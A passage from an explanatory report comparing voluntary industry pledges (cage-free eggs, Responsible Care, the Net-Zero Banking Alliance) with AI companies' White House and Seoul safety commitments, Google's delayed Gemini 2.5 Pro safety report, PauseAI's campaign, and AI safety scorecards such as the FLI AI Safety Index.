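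It is hard to say how much of the change the campaigns caused. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from 6% in 2015 to about 46%, but some of that rise may be due to laws, since ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them. The European Union has banned battery cages since 2012. The best evidence that the campaigns worked is a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which Faunalytics summarises. After allowing for the effect of laws, it found that each new pledge was associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens kept cage-free, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found that many large companies announced pledges right after a campaign targeted them, and that pledges mostly stopped when campaigning paused. This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has a full record of which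 companies the groups pressed, when and how.

### Could AI campaigners copy the egg campaigns?

Some AI safety advocates model their work on the egg campaigns, and at least one, Tyler Johnston, had worked on cage-free reform himself. The egg campaigners changed what hundreds of companies buy without waiting for a law, and they kept checking on those companies after the press lost interest. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework has made a similar promise, and a permanent group could ask every few months whether the developer was keeping it.

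The main objection is that AI campaigners have no demand as simple as "no cages". A visitor to a barn can see whether the hens are in cages, but judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate takes expertise and depends mostly on evidence the developer holds. The animal groups' record suggests that this difference matters a lot. Since 2016 they have also campaigned for the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat and has five parts, including more space, slower-growing breeds and outside audits. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 6% of these pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies had published nothing about their progress. The chicken pledge is newer and costs more, so its complexity explains only part of the gap. Still, an AI campaign that wants similar success would do better to ask for something outsiders can check, such as a safety report on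 the day of release, than for "responsible development".

Companies that buy cage-free eggs can pass the extra cost on to their customers. American producers estimate that cage-free housing adds 8 to 19% or more to their costs, and shops sell the eggs for 21 to 23 cents more per dozen. An AI developer that holds back a model for more safety tests cannot raise its price in the meantime, because the model is not yet on sale.

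Partial success also achieves less in AI. If two-thirds of food companies keep their cage-free promises, their suppliers' hens are out of cages whatever the other third does. But a single AI developer that refuses limits can undo the restraint of the rest. Egg campaigners also had many companies to choose from, so they could start with the most willing and use those early wins to persuade the others.

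This makes the egg campaigns a poor guide to whether pressure could get a developer to stop training a model, though campaigners could still borrow the method for modest demands.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, since most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it. Nash finds that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Moffet, Bregha and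 Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000.

The American code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. It required companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the form, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled nobody in the 1990s.

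In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and because they were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

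A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity. Write e for the pounds of chemical c that plant i released in year t, and w for the weight of that chemical. The plant's total is then

E(i,t) = Σ w(c) × e(c,i,t), summed over 246 chemicals.

The weight is one divided by the size of the accidental spill that triggers emergency reporting. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so releasing a pound of arsenic counts as much as releasing 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of that size in that line of business would normally emit, and used the gap between actual and expected emissions as the measure of how dirty the plant was. Finally they estimated

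yearly improvement = β′x + δ × (member of Responsible Care) + ε,

where x stands for company size, public visibility and other traits, and ε for whatever the model does not explain. If the code worked, δ should be positive.

The estimate of δ was negative, meaning that members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That second test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the code did not speed up improvement and may or may not have slowed it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest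 that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of sanctions. Poor performers had the most to gain from the reputation that came with membership and could join without changing much, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once inside, a company could complete the paperwork without making the effort (moral hazard), and because all members made the same promise, outsiders found it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones. The data did show that members were dirtier in 1990 than similar companies outside. However, the association dated from 1872 and required its members to adopt the code, so many of the dirty companies had joined long before the code existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards or that clean ones left. Their evidence is therefore stronger for members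 shirking than for the code attracting bad members.

The study has other limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The code also covered worker safety and emergency planning, which emissions data do not measure.

King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that did reduce the risk of accidents, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

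The chemical industry later tightened its code. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply to Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing called the move to mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a way to head off regulation. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective codes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside auditors. He also cites a federal report crediting his study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise, though he is hardly a neutral judge of that. Comparing successful and unsuccessful codes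 cannot isolate the effect of auditing on chemical emissions, but King's conclusion fits the earlier finding, since the original code had neither auditors nor penalties.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Environmental groups have pressed banks for decades over their lending to polluting companies, as the Rainforest Action Network did in its campaign against Citigroup. In 2021 a group of banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the United Nations Environment Programme. According to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*, members promised to reach net zero by 2050, meaning that they would remove as much carbon from the atmosphere as they emitted. The promise covered their loans and investments as well as their own operations, and they also had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. According to Mexico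 Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025), the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, with more than 40% of the world's banking assets.

Large banks began to leave the alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election. The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada (ESG Dive, 2025). To try to keep the rest, the alliance issued more flexible guidance on climate targets in April 2025 (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). In August it paused its work and asked members to vote on becoming a looser body that would only offer guidance. On 3 October it announced the result and closed immediately.

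One explanation is political and legal. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. Competitors who agree on how they will lend can look like a cartel, even if their purpose is to protect the climate. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) also traces the first departures to fear of lawsuits. The timing and location fit, since the departures began in the United States, where the threat was greatest, just after an election that made it more credible. Singapore's three member banks, which faced less of this pressure, carried on with their net-zero plans. Antitrust law had also limited the penalties that the chemical association could impose, and it would be a problem for AI developers who agreed with each other to slow down.

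Another explanation is commercial. A bank that took the promise literally would turn away oil and gas clients, and a bank outside the alliance could take them on. This would have become more expensive under a president who wanted more drilling. But the members had probably not given up much business by then. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* cites an annual report, which the club writes with the Rainforest Action Network and others, showing that banks kept funding new fossil fuel projects. If that is right, the banks left mainly to avoid losing business in the future.

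The Sierra Club judged the big American banks' internal targets insufficient to meet global climate goals. The alliance's weak rules can't explain why the banks left when they did, because the rules were no stricter while the alliance was growing, but they may explain why leaving was so easy. A bank that had changed little could leave without undoing anything, and most of the big American banks could say that they were keeping their own targets, but Wells Fargo dropped its targets. The Sierra Club campaigner Ben Cushing considers these internal commitments far more important than belonging to an alliance, so in his view the closure itself did limited damage.

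A sister group of investment firms, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. It survived by dropping its central demand, announcing in October that it would no longer ask members to commit to net-zero portfolios by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

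## The White House and Seoul safety pledges

AI companies made their first joint safety pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven of them made promises to the White House about testing, security and public reporting, and nine more companies signed over the next year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Both pledges were voluntary, so a company that broke them could damage its reputation but faced no penalty.

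It isn't clear how much campaigners helped obtain either pledge. Governments convened the companies and announced the results, and at Seoul they asked for something that a few developers were already doing. Campaigners' role afterwards is much clearer. Watchdogs tracked which companies had kept their promises, and in 2025 the activist group PauseAI organised a protest and a parliamentary letter against Google for releasing a model without a safety report.

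### Eight promises to the White House

The first seven companies to sign the White House pledge were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities, known as red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would mark AI-generated audio and images so that people could recognise them, and report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and testing. They also promised to research risks to society, such as bias,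 and to use AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

The pledge was meant to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. At first it applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the pledge also covered companies well behind the leaders. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the companies' promises stayed in place.

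### Scoring the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each of them. Write s(c,i) for the score of company c on indicator i. The company's total is then

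score(c) = Σ s(c,i) / 30, summed over the 30 indicators.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, a score of 83.3%. Promises with more indicators count for more of the total. Public reporting has seven, almost a quarter of the score, while the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws has two.

The researchers accepted only evidence the companies had published themselves, such as system cards, technical reports, blog posts and usage policies. They ignored leaks and press reports, partly so that each company would control its own score through what it chose to disclose. They ran an automated search for documents they had missed and read the results. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the wording of the pledge left a lot of room for interpretation.

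The average score was 53%. Anthropic ranked second, behind OpenAI, with 80%, followed by Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development. The highest score outside the Forum was IBM's 53.3%. Apple came last with four of 30 indicators (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

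The Forum has published technical reports meant to help its members keep such promises, but its members may also have done better because they include the biggest developers, which have more to report and more people to write the reports. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69% against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Two months' difference hardly explains such a gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the pledge. If so, much of the pledge described existing practice at the leading companies.

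### The promises kept best and worst

The companies' highest average score was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated audio and images. That average is inflated because eight of the sixteen made no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Apple was the exception, with none of the four points. It had announced that it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so.

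The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which counts Palantir as having full marks by default because, as far as the researchers know, it builds no frontier models. Anthropic was the only company to show that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company might have good reason to keep quiet about its security, since details could help a thief. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published evidence that met it, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

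Scores for rewarding people who report flaws averaged 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The low scores are odd, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. No company earned points for helping citizens understand the technology.

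### How a vague promise becomes a score

The White House promise on societal risk reads, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A trust and safety team deals with abuse of a company's products, but the text doesn't define the term or say what it means to empower one, so Wang and colleagues had to supply a test. A company passed if it explicitly named such a team and its documents showed that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks such as bias and misinformation.

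Google passed because it had written that its trust and safety team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launched, which gave the team a formal role in the decision. Inflection, a much smaller company, passed because it had said that its safety team could block malicious users and add protections.

OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic failed because its stated company-wide goal of speeding up safety work did not show that any particular team had power. Meta also failed, although it had built several safety tools and published them for other developers. Each failure was scored as zero, which lowered the company's total by one point out of thirty, or 3.3 percentage points.

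The scores depend on what companies disclose, so they don't show that Inflection took safety more seriously than Anthropic. A company can score a point with a well-chosen paragraph about a weak team, but it scores zero if it never publicly describes a large and powerful one. Another researcher could also fairly have decided that OpenAI's committee was close enough to count.

The promise to protect children was equally vague. Meta received the point for working with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse material, although its end-to-end encryption hides such abuse from anyone trying to detect it. The researchers knew this, but their rule was to credit any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against it. They came to doubt whether promises this general mean much.

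### What public evidence can't show

A zero in the study means the researchers found no published proof. The company may still have kept its promise, since only the pledge's public reporting commitment required publication. A company may also be unable to publish proof, for example when it has shared information with a government in confidence.

High scores are uncertain too. In the indicator-by-indicator scores, Palantir earned 14 points, seven of them by default for promises about kinds of model it did not make. More importantly, a published document proves that a company does something, but not that the pledge is the reason. Showing that would require knowing what the company would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, six months after making a commitment, on what they have changed.

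Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the pledge, and the researchers disagreed with parts of them. Meta said it had shared information about risks by releasing material on its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a programme that paid outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists all the company's commitments beside what it has done about each.

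They mainly criticized the pledge's design. The White House had not arranged for anyone to monitor whether companies kept their promises or to tell the public. On the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did some of this by writing to the seven original signatories, six of which replied. Academics scored the companies a year later, but had no power to demand documents. As with the chemical industry's early Responsible Care code, each company was in effect judging itself.

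### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge was narrower and came with a deadline. The UK government's announcement on 21 May 2024 listed sixteen signatories, including China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Companies that had not already published a safety framework agreed to do so. Signatories would define in advance which risks they considered intolerable and, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level, which amounts to a pledge to pause. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, companies had to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France, and explain publicly any later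 changes.

Several developers had been publishing such documents since September 2023, and the summit's hosts spread the practice through a pledge that committed the rest to do the same.

Some observers doubted the value of another voluntary pledge. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted that at the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British testing body that access. The British government replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told Tech Monitor that he welcomed the pledge but that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

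### Who published a framework

Several companies published their frameworks only in the last days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of companies' frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines a March 2025 copy of that list with the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

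| Framework | Original Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft by March 2025, on the published list by December 2025 | xAI |
| Not on the published list in December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Four more companies had joined the pledge by December. At that time, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Magic and Nvidia, which had not been among the original sixteen.

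Ten of the sixteen companies, including all the best-known American developers, did what they had promised, at least on paper. Of the seven that had no finished framework in March 2025, only xAI had one nine months later. Some of the other six may not have been training models near the frontier, in which case a framework would have had little to cover. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which compete with the leading developers on large language models.

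A company can publish a framework that leaves out part of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, released a tracker nine days after the deadline and judged that most signatories had not fully met the pledge. It named Mistral, xAI and Meta, although METR counts Meta among the companies that published a framework. The two lists are compatible because METR's records whether a framework exists, while The Midas Project compared each company's framework with the full wording of the pledge. The group worried that companies were gaining a good reputation from their promises without following through. Its tracker served the same purpose as the egg campaigners' report cards, but with far fewer companies to set against one another.

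### A model without a report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, without publishing a model card.

Journalists were the first to notice that the model had no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes the card when the product formally launches. Google had still not published a card on 9 April. Fortune (2025) contrasted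 the omission with the pledges Google had made in Washington and Seoul, and with a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich countries that also calls for public reporting of what models can do.

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document, in which it reported that the model showed significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

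PauseAI wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can show that advanced systems will be safe, but it asked Google for much less. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI announced its biggest demonstration up to then, outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 30 June, and said it was asking only that Google honour the promises it had already made. It wanted Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models, and to name the government agencies and independent testers involved with each release and say when they tested the model.

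Members of PauseAI's British branch then emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter signed by 60 parliamentarians from several parties. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. The signatories called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and repeated the three demands. Speaking to TIME, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that let the public experiment with a new vehicle and give feedback when the brakes failed. Most of these politicians would probably not have signed a call to halt AI development, but they could ask a company to honour its pledges.

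A Google spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests frontier models), rigorously checked its models. Google named three other testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

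### Had Google broken its word?

Whether Google broke its pledges depends on the clause. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* relies on two of the Seoul commitments. One required companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". Google says it tested the model before deploying it, and "as appropriate" lets a company decide when outside evaluation is called for. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of this commitment, which seems right, since a government institute that receives a model after release can't influence the decision to release it.

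The other commitment required companies to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risk, if they did. Google had declined to answer when Fortune asked about the British institute, and it did not disclose in its published reports up to June whether governments had been involved. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation, and the charge is hard to rebut because even a statement that no government was involved would have satisfied the wording. In August, five months after the release, Google gave TIME most of the missing information.

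Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals, so it could not argue that the model was too weak for the pledges to cover. OpenAI made that argument the same spring, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google's defence was about timing, and it benefited from the vagueness that Wang and colleagues had complained of. The pledges called for public reporting but did not define exactly when a model counts as released.

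A demand for a safety report on the day of release is easy to check, but it turned out to depend on what counts as a release. If a company may call a product used by millions "experimental", it can delay the report for as long as it keeps the label, so PauseAI was sensible to make the definition of deployment its first demand.

### Why Google?

Other companies had arguably done worse. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by the end of August. Meta's report on Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first card. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and took 22 days to publish a safety report, as long as Google had taken. Some people who follow AI safety objected that the campaign had singled out a company that published more test results than most of its rivals.

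Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, said the group was also concerned about the other cases but had chosen Google because it was close. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, is still based in London, and British politicians can press it more easily than a company in California. Supporters of the letter added that Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety. An accusation of bad faith does more damage to a company with a good reputation.

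This fits Baron and Diermeier's model of activism, which predicts that the company most likely to respond will draw the most pressure. It also raises Johnston's worry about punishing the companies that do something. Google had signed the pledge, published a framework and eventually released a report, yet it was the one with protesters outside its office. But the protesters were asking for something specific that Google could easily deliver, and if nobody enforced the pledge against its most respectable signatory, it would be unlikely to bind anyone else. The campaign's weakness was that PauseAI's final aim is a moratorium, so Google could expect reporting on time to end this complaint but not the protests.

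### What changed at Google

The campaign deserves little credit for the model card. Google promised one on 2 April, before PauseAI's protest or letter, and published it two weeks later, after critical articles in the technology press. The 17-page supplement came out two months before the protest.

Google publicly conceded none of the three demands between the protest and the letter, but the letter did lead it to disclose when the British institute had received the model. Google had not answered Fortune's question about the institute in April, but it admitted to TIME, which was preparing an article on the letter, that the institute had received the model late. PauseAI's complaint that Google would not say who tested its models had more effect when a reporter covering the 60 parliamentarians took it up than when protesters made it outside the company's office.

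Google gave the institute access to the later Gemini 3 Pro before release. PauseAI's British branch has claimed partial credit, and the timing is suggestive, since Google had only recently admitted that it had not done so with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But early access for government testers had been on the agenda since the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Google may have wanted the institute's help with a more capable model for its own reasons, so the letter was probably one influence among several.

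Miller drew a different lesson, telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for real regulation. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became the British technology secretary, said he would require leading developers to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI legislation to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

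## Report cards on AI companies

Unlike PauseAI's campaign over one company's late report, a scorecard covers many companies and comes out again a few months later, so the company at the bottom cannot simply wait for attention to fade. The main scorecard for AI safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index gives companies the letter grades that American schools use. In July 2026, no company got better than a C+, and three of the nine failed.

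The Future of Life Institute says it wants to offset the effects of competition by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Animal welfare groups have the same aim when they issue report cards on eggs, but those report cards record whether a company has kept one promise. An AI safety grade combines several experts' opinions of dozens of practices, so it is harder to say what the grade means or why it changed.

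### How a company gets its grade

The institute's staff start with a list of practices, called indicators, and gather evidence on each one for every company. The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, handling of incidents, military use |
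| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies and limits risks, and who decides |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, pledges signed, stance on regulation |

Most of the evidence is public and includes system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press reports. The staff also email each company a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026, about matters that companies seldom publish. They sort all this evidence into grading sheets. The sheet on rules for model behaviour describes Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values it wants its model to have, and OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rule-book of about 28,000 words. According to the sheet, Meta has promised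 such a document and the other six companies have none. Survey answers sometimes reflect poorly on a company. For example, OpenAI answered that it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

A panel of outside experts, seven in 2026, then grades the companies. Five of the seven were professors who work on AI, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The others were Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer reads the sheets for the domains they know best and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The institute supplies a grading scale but no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer may base the risk assessment grade on outside testing while another weighs all six indicators equally.

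The rest is averaging. Write g(r,c,d) for the grade that reviewer r gives company c in domain d, turned into a number (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, and a plus or minus adds or takes off 0.3), and n(d) for the number of reviewers who graded that domain. Then

domain score(c,d) = Σ g(r,c,d) / n(d), summed over those reviewers,

overall score(c) = Σ domain score(c,d) / 6, summed over the six domains.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has or how serious its subject is. An F for having no plan to control superhuman AI therefore lowers a company's total no more than an F for sharing too little information.

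The institute converts the overall score back into a letter, apparently by taking the highest letter whose value the score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3.

The 2026 edition is loosely worded on existential safety. The Future of Life Institute's web page, the two-page summary and the full report all state that no company exceeds a C- in this domain. That is literally true, but D+ is the figure to use, because the tables in the summary and the full report show it was the best grade. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The full report contradicts itself about OpenAI's overall grade, which is a C in the tables and a C+ in the text.

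### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, graded six companies on 42 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C and Meta last with an F. Only xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, gave substantial answers to the institute's 85-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. The institute lowered the transparency grade of any company that did not engage with the survey by one step, to encourage more companies to reply next time.

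The table shows these scores beside those from the summer 2025, winter 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
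| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the six companies that appear in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in 2026. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, seven scored lower the second time, though the top three lost less than a tenth of a point each.

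Meta was the exception, publishing a fuller safety framework and answering the survey in substance for the first time. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not respond in 2026 and dropped from fourth place to seventh. Over the same period, Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. Survey participation may partly explain both changes, since replying is one of the ten indicators in that domain, and the replies also give reviewers evidence for other domains.

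### What a change of 0.01 means

The institute changed several parts of its measurement between December 2025, when Anthropic scored 2.67, and July 2026, when it scored 2.66. It added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Two of the eight reviewers left the panel and Trager joined it. The companies had new models, and Mistral was added to the list. Adding a company shouldn't affect the others' grades, because reviewers grade against a fixed standard rather than ranking the companies. Any of the other changes could have moved Anthropic's score even if its conduct had stayed the same.

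The near-identical totals also conceal quite large changes in individual grades. Anthropic's grades rose by one step in four domains: current harms and safety frameworks from C+ to B-, existential safety from D to D+, and governance from B- to B. Its grades fell two steps in risk assessment, from B to C+, and one step in information sharing, from A- to B+, which cancelled out the gains.

The Index also could not detect a change as small as 0.01. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives a B instead of a C, the domain score rises by a quarter of a point and the company's total by about 0.04. Even if all seven reviewers had graded the domain, the total would rise by more than 0.02. One reviewer's choice between adjacent letter grades therefore changes a company's total by more than the difference between Anthropic's two scores, and by about as much as OpenAI's fall from C+ to C.

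Larger changes are more informative, especially when a specific event explains them. OpenAI gained a full point between 2024 and 2025, far more than any single reviewer could have caused. But the institute also shortened its list of indicators over that period. Carbon offsets and web data collection counted in 2024 but are missing from the 2026 list. The institute describes its indicators as largely stable between editions, which is fair for the last two editions but much less so for the first and fourth.

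### Other ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, is narrower and scores companies only on disclosure. Its 100 indicators include where training data came from, how large a model is and how people use it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies in December 2025, with an average of 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14.

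xAI scores badly on both indexes, but OpenAI's results differ. The Future of Life Institute's panel has ranked OpenAI second in every edition since July 2025. Among the six companies scored every year on transparency, OpenAI and Meta have fallen from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two. OpenAI earned no points for basic information about its models, such as their size and components. Both results can be right, because a company can run extensive safety tests while keeping the design of its models secret. IBM's transparency score of 95 reflects how open it is about its models, not how safe they are.

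SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. The institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and its evidence for the safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index, though the institute's reviewers do the scoring. SaferAI's ratings are therefore not an independent check on the index. The existential safety domain relies in the same way on AI Lab Watch, a tracker by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. He last updated it in September 2025, so the institute's staff had to add later research themselves. Several ratings may thus agree partly because they draw on the same few people's work.

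A reader can trace every point in Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no scores for the White House pledge. The Future of Life Institute's method allows for more expert judgement, but its grades are much harder to trace. The institute publishes the evidence in full and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the panel agreed on a C or split between a B and a D.

### Do grades change what companies do?

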